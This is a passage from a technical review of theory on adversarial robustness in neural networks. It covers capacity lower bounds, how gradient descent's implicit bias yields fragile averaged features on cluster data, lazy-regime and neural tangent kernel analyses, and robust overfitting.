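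Li and Li point out, though, that the gap narrows on both data sets at the largest sizes. The narrowing on CIFAR-10 is small and had to happen eventually, because robust training accuracy cannot exceed 100%. But robust test accuracy was still rising, by almost 4 points between the last two sizes. If classifying photographs robustly required an exponentially large network, a fourfold increase in parameters should bring hardly any improvement.

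After adversarial training, the small MNIST networks gave every image the same label, although standard training made the same networks accurate. Li and Li take this as support for the theory. The result could also be a failure of training, because accuracy jumps from chance to almost perfect between factors 8 and 12. The narrow CIFAR-10 networks seem more likely to have lacked capacity, because they fitted part of the training set.

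The trained networks also differ from the classifier in Lemma 4.5. If that classifier were built from a standard CIFAR-10 network, its robust test accuracy would be close to zero, while the trained networks reach 43% to 50%. They are also smaller. The MNIST network at factor 12 has fewer than half a million weights, about 1% of $ND$, and the widest CIFAR-10 network has about 46 million, less than a third of $ND$. The trained networks probably protect many training images with shared features instead of a separate ball for each, and memorize only the images those features don't protect.

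### Whether size is the obstacle

The lower bound is for the worst distribution, which requires exponentially many training examples as well as exponentially many parameters. In the cube, a training set reveals the coin tosses only for the corners it contains. At any other corner, the attacker sets the last coordinate to 0.5 and the classifier has to guess, so its robust error there is at least one half on average over the coin tosses. Even unlimited parameters would not help without exponentially many examples. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that for some distributions the number of training examples needed to generalize exceeds the size of the network needed to represent the data.

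Photographs are unlikely to be this hard to classify robustly, since an animal's class does not depend on a separate coin toss for every possible background. Li and colleagues also proved that if the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension $k$ inside the input space, a network of size $\exp(O(k))$ is enough for low robust test error. This size is still exponential in $k$, so whether such a network is practical depends on $k$ and on the constant in the exponent.

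Training may not find a small robust network even where one exists, and the same holds for small memorizing networks. Egosi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can robustly memorize with logarithmic width. In Li and Li's theorem on patch data, a single pair of filters along the signal vector would have withstood the training attack on new examples too, so network size was not the problem.

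Network size also cannot explain why robust overfitting sets in partway through training, since the number of parameters never changes. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the network reached a more robust classifier and then moved away from it. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) instead model adversarial training with momentum as a system that evolves step by step, and prove bounds on robust generalization that change during training.

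## How gradient descent can make networks fragile when the data contain no fragile feature

In the patch model, standard training produces a fragile network because the data contain a weak signal spread across many patches. A competing explanation uses data with only strong class signals. A small two-layer network can classify these data robustly, but gradient descent still converges to a fragile network. This happens because of the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach a particular kind of solution when many different networks fit the training data.

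The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ each have length $\sqrt d$ and are at right angles to each other, or nearly so. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, much as the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all belong to the class "even". An example is a centre plus Gaussian noise, and the attacks are $\ell_2$ perturbations. Two centres lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations much longer than half that distance. With $d=10{,}000$, each centre has length 100 and the limit is about 71.

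### The bias towards large margins

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $a$. A two-layer ReLU network

$$f(x)=\sum_r v_r\max(\langle w_r,x\rangle+b_r,\,0)$$

has this property, with power 2. Its predictions therefore depend only on the direction of the full list of weights $\theta$ and not on its length.

Under the logistic loss, the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks as the weights grow but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2019) and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky (2020) worked out where their direction ends up. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the direction converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions,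 of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

This problem asks for the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A KKT point need not be the best solution, or even a local optimum. But the conditions fix the form of every hidden unit:

$$w_r=v_r\sum_i\lambda_i y_i s_{ir}\,x_i,\qquad b_r=v_r\sum_i\lambda_i y_i s_{ir}.$$

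Here $\lambda_i\ge0$ is zero unless example $i$ has a margin of exactly 1, and $s_{ir}$ is the slope of unit $r$ on that example, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. So each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, and its bias is the sum of the same coefficients.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights with margin 1 give the boundary furthest from the training examples, which suggests that a bias toward small weights should help robustness. In a network with hidden units, the smallest weights need not give the furthest boundary.

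### Three networks for the same clusters

With 50 clusters in each class, at least three networks classify the 100 centres correctly. The first has one unit per class, pointing along the sum of that class's centres. The second has one unit per cluster. The third adds a negative bias to each of the second network's units, so that each computes $\max(2\langle\mu_j,x\rangle/d-1,\,0)$ and outputs zero when $\langle\mu_j,x\rangle$ is below $d/2$. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights that gives each network a margin of 1, and the length of the shortest perturbation that makes it misclassify a centre.

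| Network | Sum of squared weights | Shortest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 0.28 | 10 |
| One unit per cluster | 2 | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, with thresholds | 200 | 50 |

The most robust network needs about 700 times the squared weight of the least robust one, and most of that comes from the thresholds. An input has length 100, so a weight vector of length 0.02 can produce a response of 2, but a threshold of 1 needs a bias of 1. The KKT conditions rule out such thresholds here, because a unit that points at a single example has a bias of only about $1/d$ of its response, with the same sign as the response.

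The attack on the averaged network changes how much of each centre's direction an input contains. An input at a positive centre contains 100 of that centre's direction and 0 of the other 99. The attacker lowers the amounts of all 50 positive directions by 1 and raises those of all 50 negative directions by 1. The positive total falls from 100 to 50, the negative total rises from 0 to 50, and the scores are tied. The perturbation has length $\sqrt{100}=10$, or in general $\sqrt{d/k}$. Cluster noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate already shifts each amount by about 1, but these shifts are random and mostly cancel, while the attacker's all favour the negative class.

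The thresholds stop this. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the network with thresholds withstands every $\ell_2$ perturbation up to $\sqrt d/3$, about 33 here. Such a perturbation leaves the input's own amount at about 67 or more and every other amount at about 33 or less, so only the correct unit is active. Spreading small changes over many directions defeated the hand-built robust filters in the patch model, but it does not work here.

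In one sense, these data do contain a fragile feature. Every example has a component of about 14 along the sum of its class's cluster centres, and an attack of length 14 can erase that component. This sum is a non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, and Li and colleagues also describe it as one. However, it consists entirely of robust features, so it can't be removed from the data without changing the cluster centres.

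### Fragile on the training set, whatever the width

A table of three networks does not show which one training finds. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that every KKT point is fragile. Their training set has $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$, nearly at right angles, with labels that may be arbitrary. If the inner product of any two inputs is at most $cd$ for some constant $c<1$, a network with one thresholded unit per example withstands any attack on the training set shorter than about $\tfrac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$. Nevertheless, for every KKT point, the single vector

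$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\big(\sqrt{d/m}\big)$$

changes the prediction on all $m$ training examples when the attacker subtracts $y_i z$ from $x_i$. (The bound assumes that each class has a fixed share of the examples.)

The proof for a positive example first uses the KKT conditions to show that every training example has a margin of exactly 1. It then shows that subtracting $z$ cannot raise the contribution of any unit with a positive output weight. Units with negative output weights may be inactive at the original input, but their biases are small, so a small part of the perturbation brings them all to the point of activation. The rest lowers the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

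The result holds for any width and any initial weights, as long as training reaches zero loss. It covers only small training sets, with at most about $d/3$ examples if they are exactly orthogonal and about $\sqrt d$ if they point in random directions. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that networks trained on larger sets are fragile too. They trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one perturbation far shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predicted labels of all of these points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

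### Accurate on new data and still fragile

A network that has fitted random labels may be fragile for reasons that don't apply to one that has learned something. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by proving fragility for networks that generalize on the cluster data. With at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, enough to include every cluster, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if the network has far more weights than examples. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster is equally accurate and withstands attacks of length up to $\sqrt d/8$. But for every KKT point, a single vector along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, changes the prediction on almost all new examples.

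That vector depends only on the data distribution, so the same perturbation works on nearly every input and on every network that gradient flow could reach. This matches two well-known observations about adversarial examples in practice. Li and Li's attack on patch data also does not use the trained weights, but it requires knowing which patches are weak in each input.

Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If the clusters are tight, this nearest-neighbour rule is accurate too, and an attacker needs a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ to make it misclassify. Both classifiers use the same data, so the difference in robustness must come from the networks that training produces. This comparison is the strongest argument for the rival account.

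However, the theorem's conditions are demanding. When the noise has standard deviation 1, Frei and colleagues' assumption requires more than a million dimensions for even two clusters. When the noise is much smaller, $1/\sqrt d$ per coordinate, 10,000 dimensions allow 26 clusters. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate the geometry, but the theorem does not cover the case they come from.

### How the averaging happens

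The KKT results describe the limit of infinitely long training, which networks approach slowly. In known cases, the distance from the limit shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate continually and push the loss below $10^{-30}$ to get close. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies this convergence rate in the context of adversarial robustness.

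Li and colleagues avoided the limit by following ordinary gradient descent from small initial weights for a finite number of steps. Their network fixes the output weights, at $+1/m$ for $m$ units and $-1/m$ for the other $m$. They write each unit as a sum of cluster centres and noise vectors, as the patch proofs do for filters. For a positive unit, the coefficient of centre $j$ changes at each step by

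$$\frac{\eta}{nm}\,\|\mu_j\|^2\sum_{i\in\text{cluster }j}\frac{1}{1+e^{y_if(x_i)}}\;\mathbb 1\{\text{the unit is active on } x_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n$ the number of training examples.

After the first step, every positive unit is active on every positive training example, so the indicator is 1 for all of that class's clusters. The remaining factor depends on the margin. If one cluster had a smaller margin than the others, its examples would get larger updates until the margins evened out. All the coefficients therefore grow together, roughly like $\log(\eta t)$, and each unit ends up close to the sum of its class's centres. The ReLU has the same slope for every active input, so no centre's coefficient can outgrow the others the way the leading signal's did under the cubic activation of the patch networks.

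Their Theorem 4.5 states that the trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The proof uses an attack four times as long as the tie calculation requires for balanced classes, to leave room for errors. The theorem assumes that $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$ and that the learning rate is at most of order $1/d^2$.

The averaging still appeared in simulations with only 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters. It persisted with 50,000 training examples instead of 1,000, with noise twice as strong as the signal, and with centres of unequal length. Larger learning rates and larger initial weights weakened it, and Li and colleagues conclude that both have to be small. Weakening the averaging does not make the network robust in the long run, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues covers any starting weights, and a network can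 be a fragile KKT point without being a neat average.

### Finer labels

If averaging occurs because the labels lump clusters together, then labels that separate them should help. Li and colleagues trained a similar network to name each example's cluster, not just its class, then summed the cluster probabilities within each class to get a two-class answer. They proved that each unit now turns towards a single cluster centre. The units have no thresholds, but the softmax has a similar effect. It exponentiates the scores, so the largest one dominates and many small shifts in the other clusters' scores have little effect.

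The proof guarantees robustness up to $\sqrt d/10$, a constant fraction of the largest possible radius. With 100 clusters, however, this guaranteed radius is only 10, the same distance at which the averaged network fails, so the proven advantage appears only with more than 100 clusters.

Finer labels do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies every cluster correctly but still fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, because each of its units contains the class sum as well as its own centre. Gradient descent from small weights does not reach that network, and its implicit bias here favours the robust solution.

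To test the remedy on images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet18, a standard image network, on the two group labels and another on the original ten labels. They did the same for MNIST, grouping the digits into odd and even. The networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-way task for both data sets, under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. When they retrained only the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network, units trained on two labels mixed the five classes of a group, while units trained on ten labels mostly kept them apart.

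The image results fit the theory, but ten labels also carry more information about each picture, which could improve a network in ways unrelated to averaging. Standard training on CIFAR-10 already uses all ten labels, and the resulting networks still have almost no robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. If averaging causes this fragility, it must also occur within each class, across unlabelled kinds of cat or truck.

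### When the bias favours robustness

The averaging also depends on the activation. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU by a power of it, divided by a power of the weight length to keep the network homogeneous:

$$f_p(x)=\sum_r v_r\,\frac{\max(\langle w_r,x\rangle,0)^p}{\|w_r\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU network without biases. When the initial weights are tiny, the units first change direction and only later grow. While they turn, each centre pulls on a unit in proportion to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Suppose a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre of its class and 0.3 with another. For $p=1$ both centres pull equally, and the unit moves towards their average. For $p=3$ the pulls are 0.36 and 0.09, and the unit tends towards the nearer centre.

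A network with one such unit per cluster is as robust as the data allow for any $p\ge2$, without thresholds. In the running example its critical radius is 71, compared with 10 for the averaged network. The attacker's small shifts no longer add up to the true class's score. Increasing 50 wrong-class amounts by 2 each gives a total of 100 when $p=1$, which equals the true class's score. When $p=2$, the total is $50\times2^2=200$, while the true class's score is $100^2=10{,}000$.

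Min and Vidal proved these radii for networks they built by hand, and proved the turning behaviour only for a training set containing just the exact centres. They conjectured that full training from small weights reaches the averaged network for $p=1$ and the per-cluster network for $p\ge3$. Li and colleagues proved the $p=1$ case for their network with fixed output weights. Judging by its title, a later paper, *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*, proves the robust case (a GMM is a mixture of Gaussian clusters).

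The conjecture held in simulations with ten clusters. When networks classified MNIST digits as odd or even, larger $p$ also gave more robustness and slightly higher clean accuracy, but the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that with larger $p$ the hidden layer keeps more distinct patterns within each class.

As in the patch model, a steeper activation favors one strong signal over many weak ones, so how fragile standard training makes a network depends partly on the choice of activation, not only on the data.

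### Adversarial training on clusters

None of these theorems covers adversarial training, but Li and colleagues ran one experiment on it. They used the simulated data with 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, where an averaged network fails at an $\ell_2$ perturbation of about $\sqrt{3072/10}\approx17.5$. They trained with PGD at $\ell_2$ radii of 20 and 40 and found the best robustness at 40, roughly half the distance between two centres. The resulting network was much more robust than one given standard training. Its units partly separated the clusters, though less clearly than those of a network trained on the finer cluster labels, which was also slightly more robust.

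One would expect this if the attack removes the advantage of averaging. At a radius of 40, an averaged network misclassifies its training examples, so its loss stays high until the units separate. The experiment used 1,000 examples and a network ten times wider than the one for standard training. Li and colleagues did not test whether adversarial training also memorized noise.

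## What analyses with nearly fixed weights show

In the cluster proofs, the weight vectors of hidden units rotate far from their random initial directions and end up as sums of cluster centres. Other theoretical work studies the lazy regime, in which networks are so wide that these vectors hardly rotate. This makes convergence much easier to prove and gives exact formulas for training, but a lazy network cannot learn a feature in the sense of the patch proofs.

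### A network that behaves like a linear model

Let $\theta_0$ be the random starting weights. While the weights $\theta$ stay close to them, the network is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\big\rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ is a long list of numbers that depends on the input and the starting weights but not on the training. Training only chooses how to weight these fixed features. The inner product of two such lists,

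$$\Theta(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\big\rangle,$$

is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs look to the untrained network. With infinite width, suitable random starting weights and a small learning rate, the approximation becomes exact and the kernel stays constant throughout training.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, use a two-layer ReLU network that shows how so little movement can be enough:

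$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\max(\langle w_s,x\rangle,0).$$

The signs $a_s=\pm1$ are fixed, inputs have length 1, and each weight vector $w_s$ starts as $d$ standard Gaussian numbers, so its length is about $\sqrt d$. A network is in the lazy regime if every $w_s$ is within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its starting value, for some constant $C_0$. With $d=784$, $m=100{,}000$ and $C_0=10$, each vector has length about 28 and moves by at most about 0.03. But all $m$ movements together can change the output by up to $C_0$, which is enough to change the predicted label.

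Since the model is linear, the usual training losses are convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For the squared loss there is even a formula for the network at every time $t$. Averaged over the starting weights, it is

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and labels.

The drawback is that no unit can turn towards a signal. In Wang and colleagues' network, the amount of a signal $u$ in a unit starts at a random value of about 1 and changes by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as the width $m$ grows. But on some data, networks are efficient because their units turn towards signals. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) considers targets that depend on the input only through its projection onto $k$ directions. Feature learning there means recovering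 those directions in the first layer, which reduces the effective dimension of the problem from $d$ to $k$.

### Adversarial training reaches low training loss

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general proof that adversarial training converges, working in the lazy regime. The proof allows any attack algorithm that respects the perturbation radius. This makes the problem harder than ordinary training, because a tiny change in the weights can lead the attack to a completely different perturbation, so the attacked loss need not be continuous in the weights. The proof therefore treats the attack as an adversary that chooses a new loss function at every step. Online learning theory guarantees that gradient descent does almost as well in this setting as the best fixed choice of weights if the losses are convex,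 and in the lazy regime they are nearly convex.

For a ReLU network with $H$ layers, Gao and colleagues project the weights back after each step, so that each layer stays within $R/\sqrt m$ of its start. Their Theorem 4.1 requires a width of at least order

$$\max\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\nu^7},\;d^2\Big),$$

where $\nu$ is the tolerance on the loss. After about $R^2H^2/\nu^2$ steps, the attacked training loss has at some step come within $\nu$ of the best robust loss available in the allowed region. Halving the tolerance multiplies the required width by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. Two-layer networks with a smooth activation need only order $R^4/\nu^2$ units and no projection.

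This is useful only if the region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues assume that the function space of the tangent kernel contains a function that gives nearly the right label throughout the ball around every training point. This assumption holds for many activations, but the radius $R$ needed to reach such a function is in general exponential in the input dimension. Under the assumption, the attacked training loss of a wide enough two-layer network falls below $\nu$.

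The result covers only the attack used in training and gives no guarantee for new data. Gao and colleagues remark that low robust error seems harder to achieve on new data than on the training data.

### One gradient step fools a lazy network

Wang and colleagues proved that networks in their lazy regime are fragile, however they were trained. For any fixed input of length 1, with high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step of length $O(1/\sqrt d)$ on the input changes the predicted label for every network in the regime at once. The robust error at roughly this radius is therefore at least 90% for any data distribution on the unit sphere.

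The proof shows that the output is small compared with its gradient. On an input of length 1, the output is at most a constant, because the random signs $a_s$ make most of the $m$ terms cancel. The gradient with respect to the input has length at least $\sqrt d/4$ and stays almost the same over a distance of $1/\sqrt d$. A step against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least about $\sqrt d/4$ per unit of distance, so a step of length $C/\sqrt d$, for some constant $C$, reverses the output's sign.

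The theorem requires a width between order $d^{2.4}$ and order $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If the unknown constants are set to 1, the lower limit for $d=784$ is about 8.8 million and the upper limit is about 140, so no width qualifies. Under the same assumption, some width qualifies only when $d$ is at least about three million. The evidence at realistic sizes is experimental.

Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 units to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST images of 25 to 784 pixels. All had clean test error below 1%, and the shortest successful attack shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of pixels $d$ grew. They then trained adversarially with PGD, projecting the weights back into the lazy region after each step. With 1,000 units and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 for full-size images.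 For a perturbation of length 0.2, networks became completely robust when their weight vectors could move a little more than $25/\sqrt m$, and robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero below that limit.

They take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But a limit of $25/\sqrt m$ is still within the lazy regime, with $C_0=25$ instead of 10. With 1,000 units, each vector can move by less than 3% of its starting length. The experiment shows that more movement helps, but not whether the units have to learn features.

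### Fitting the two results together

Gao and colleagues' network reaches low robust training loss, while Wang and colleagues' has high robust error on new points. The difference between training and new points does not explain the conflict, because Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to any input chosen independently of the starting weights, including the training inputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues may have assumed a robust classifier that does not exist.

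One way both results could hold is that they allow the weights to move by different amounts. In Wang and colleagues' regime, the combined movement of all the weight vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared movements) is at most the constant $C_0$. Gao and colleagues allow movement up to $R$, which depends on the data and may be exponential in $d$. The width they require grows like $R^4$, so it could also exceed Wang and colleagues' upper limit on width.

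The proof by Wang and colleagues also depends on the starting weights. One step uses a gradient of length $\sqrt d/4$, which comes from the random function the network computes before training. Gao and colleagues create the units of their two-layer network in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, so their untrained network outputs zero everywhere and its gradient with respect to the input is also zero. That step therefore fails with these starting weights, although Wang and colleagues list this difference as potentially unimportant.

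Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also attribute fragility to the function the network computes at initialization. They compare linearized networks with and without this function and conclude that badly scaled random initialization can make lazy networks less robust.

They contrast this with a fully trained network on the same task, which is to learn a quadratic function $x^\top Bx$ (plus a constant) of Gaussian inputs from unlimited data. They measure sensitivity by the average squared gradient with respect to the input, relative to that of the target function. With a quadratic activation and $m$ units, stochastic gradient descent leads to

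$$\text{sensitivity}\to\frac{\sum_{k\le m}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k\le d}\lambda_k^2},\qquad \text{test error}\to 1-\frac{\sum_{k\le m}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k\le d}\lambda_k^2},$$

where $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $B$ in decreasing order of size and the test error is relative to always predicting the average. If all eigenvalues are equal and $m=d/2$, both values are one half. A wider network is more accurate and more sensitive, but never more sensitive than the target itself. The trade-off here comes from what the network has learned, and the starting weights play no part.

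### Fitting noisy labels

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that label noise can make a lazy network fragile even without a harmful initialization. Hao and Zhang begin with linear regression in very high dimension, where the true function is robust. The inputs vary a lot in a few directions and slightly in a great many others, which form the tail. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. Earlier work had shown that this vector's clean error can still go to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. Hao and Zhang prove that its error under attack goes to infinity for every fixed perturbation radius, unless the label noise is very small.

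A rough calculation shows why. Let $T$ be the sum of the tail variances and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. The tail part of each input then has length about $\sqrt T$. The tails of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so the network can fit each example's noise through that example's own tail. This adds about $n\sigma^2/T$ to the squared length of the weight vector. An attacker who moves an input by $\epsilon$ along the weight vector then adds at least $\epsilon^2 n\sigma^2/T$ to the squared error.

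For example, with 1,000 training examples and a million tail directions of variance 0.0001 each, $T=100$. On a new clean input, the fitted noise adds only about $0.001\sigma^2$ to the squared error, because the input's tail is nearly at right angles to the tails of all the training examples. A perturbation of length 1, a tenth of the length of the tail, adds $10\sigma^2$, or 10,000 times as much.

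Without label noise, the shortest solution is a projection of the true weight vector, so it is never longer than that vector and stays robust. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose linear classifiers fitted the wrong labels in low-noise data and kept good robust error.

Hao and Zhang treat ridge regression, which penalizes the length of the weights, as a variant of adversarial training. They prove that when the variances and the true weights decrease slowly enough, no penalty achieves both a bounded error under attack and a clean error that falls as fast as it does without the penalty. If either decreases quickly, a predictor that uses only the main directions can do well on both errors.

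The fragility result extends to two-layer networks in the lazy regime. This extension assumes far more input dimensions than training examples, which is not true of CIFAR-10. It covers only standard training, so it does not explain robust overfitting.

### Robust overfitting as a return to standard training

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, used the tangent kernel to study robust overfitting in networks of any depth. They object that the memorization account covers only two-layer networks and does not explain why a network loses robustness it had already gained.

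A hard limit on the perturbation is difficult to include in equations for continuous training. Fu and Wang replace it with an attack that follows the gradient for a fixed duration $S$, with a strength $\eta_i(t)$ for training example $i$. With the squared loss and infinite width, the average network at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,y,$$

where $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for example $i$ is

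$$\Xi_i(t)=\int_0^t e^{K_i\,\eta_i(\tau)\,S}\,d\tau .$$

$K_i$ is the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to input $i$. Without an attack, every $\Xi_i(t)$ equals $t$ and the formula is the one for standard training. Under attack, the error on example $i$ grows by the factor $e^{K_i\eta_iS}$ before the network trains on it, so the network learns that example faster. $\Xi_i(t)$ is in effect the training time for example $i$.

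The clocks affect the result only while some examples remain unfitted. Suppose two examples are unrelated according to the kernel, with $\Theta(X,X)=I$, and their clocks run at speeds 1 and 2.7. At time 1, 37% of the error remains on the slower example and 7% on the faster one. At time 10, less than 0.01% remains on either. Fu and Wang prove that for small perturbations the exponential term disappears in the limit, and the network converges to exactly the solution of standard training. They argue that early stopping helps because it preserves the effect of the clocks.

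This explains why robustness would rise and then fall, but the attack in the formula is a weak version of a real one. It follows the input gradients of the untrained network, and the weight updates use the kernel features of the clean inputs. So the attack makes errors larger but never removes a signal from the features used to update the weights. In the patch model, removing the weak signal pushed the network towards the robust feature. Fu and Wang justify the simplification with a theorem in which the input dimension and the layer widths go to infinity.

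The formula also predicts a complete return to standard training, which leaves almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the network lost only part of its robustness, though longer training might have removed more of it.

### Training the clocks directly

Fu and Wang also turned the formula into an algorithm, Adv-NTK, which treats the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ as adjustable. It builds the kernel from one part of the training set and attacks the images in a held-out part with PGD. It then adjusts the entries by gradient descent to reduce the loss on those attacked images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 12,000 training images, 2,000 of them held out. The table gives robust test accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

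| Network | Adversarial training, finite width (%) | Kernel without attack (%) | Adv-NTK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

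Changing only the clocks raises the three-layer convolutional kernel's robust accuracy from 1.3% to 26.8%, so a model with fixed features can be somewhat robust. Adv-NTK optimizes the clocks directly for robustness on held-out images, however, so adversarial training may not set them in the same way.

The comparison with adversarial training is also less favourable to Adv-NTK than it looks. An accuracy of 10.0% is chance level for ten classes, so the deepest finite networks had failed to train. The column also shows networks at the end of training, after robust overfitting, and the best network from the middle of training beat Adv-NTK. Fu and Wang suspect that the non-linearity of finite networks provides the extra robustness.

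### Robust and non-robust features inside the kernel

A fixed kernel still contains features, though not learned ones. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the fully trained kernel solution into one function per eigenvector $v_i$ of $\Theta(X,X)$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,v_i^\top y .$$

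The network's output is the sum of these functions. Each is a feature in Ilyas and colleagues' broad sense, a function of the input. Its usefulness is therefore its accuracy when used alone as a classifier, and its robustness is that accuracy under attack.

They computed these features for several architectures on MNIST and on the car and aeroplane images of CIFAR-10. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret, such as the image's dominant colour. Many others were useful on clean images but failed under attack, and these looked like random noise to people.

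The eigenvalue also determines when training learns a feature. By time $t$, training has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_it}$ of feature $i$, so it learns the robust features, which have larger eigenvalues, before the fragile ones. The patch model has the reverse order, but that order depends on how the activation amplifies signals as filters grow, and filters in the lazy regime hardly grow. In both cases, standard training produces a network that relies on fragile features.

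Tsilivis and Kempe tried to make a robust classifier by keeping only the robust functions of a standard kernel. They found that the features the kernel already has were not enough to give useful accuracy together with robustness.

They also tested whether the kernel predicts which perturbations fool real networks. They computed perturbations from the kernel, without using any trained weights, and these fooled wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate about as well as attacks on the networks themselves. The kernel therefore describes vulnerability to attack accurately, at least in networks set up so that their weights barely change during training.

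### When an ordinary network becomes lazy

Networks used in practice do not start out lazy. Tsilivis and Kempe recomputed the tangent kernel while training a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both standard and adversarial training, the kernel changed direction quickly at first, then more slowly. With adversarial training, it moved further but settled much earlier, after a few epochs. Its top 20 eigenvalues, where the robust features tend to be, also accounted for a larger share of the kernel. In standard training, the kernel kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger than in adversarial training.

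These measurements suggest that the lazy account fits the later part of adversarial training but not the beginning. Once the kernel has settled, a linear model built on it may describe the rest of training well, as earlier studies found for standard training. But the kernel changes before it settles, and the changes that make it more robust occur in this early phase, which the lazy theory leaves out. The patch proofs analyse that phase for much simpler networks.

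Fu and Wang's formula might still hold if the kernel from late in training replaced the initial one. Robust overfitting sets in late, when the kernel may already be almost fixed. Long training would then lead to the solution of standard training on a kernel that adversarial training had already shaped, and this solution could keep much of the network's robustness. That would fit the partial loss of robustness in Rice and colleagues' runs better than a full return to a standard network would. Neither Fu and Wang nor Tsilivis and Kempe test this combination. One could test it directly by freezing the kernel just before robust overfitting begins and checking whether the linear model loses robustness at the same rate as the network.

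## Why networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples still classify clean data

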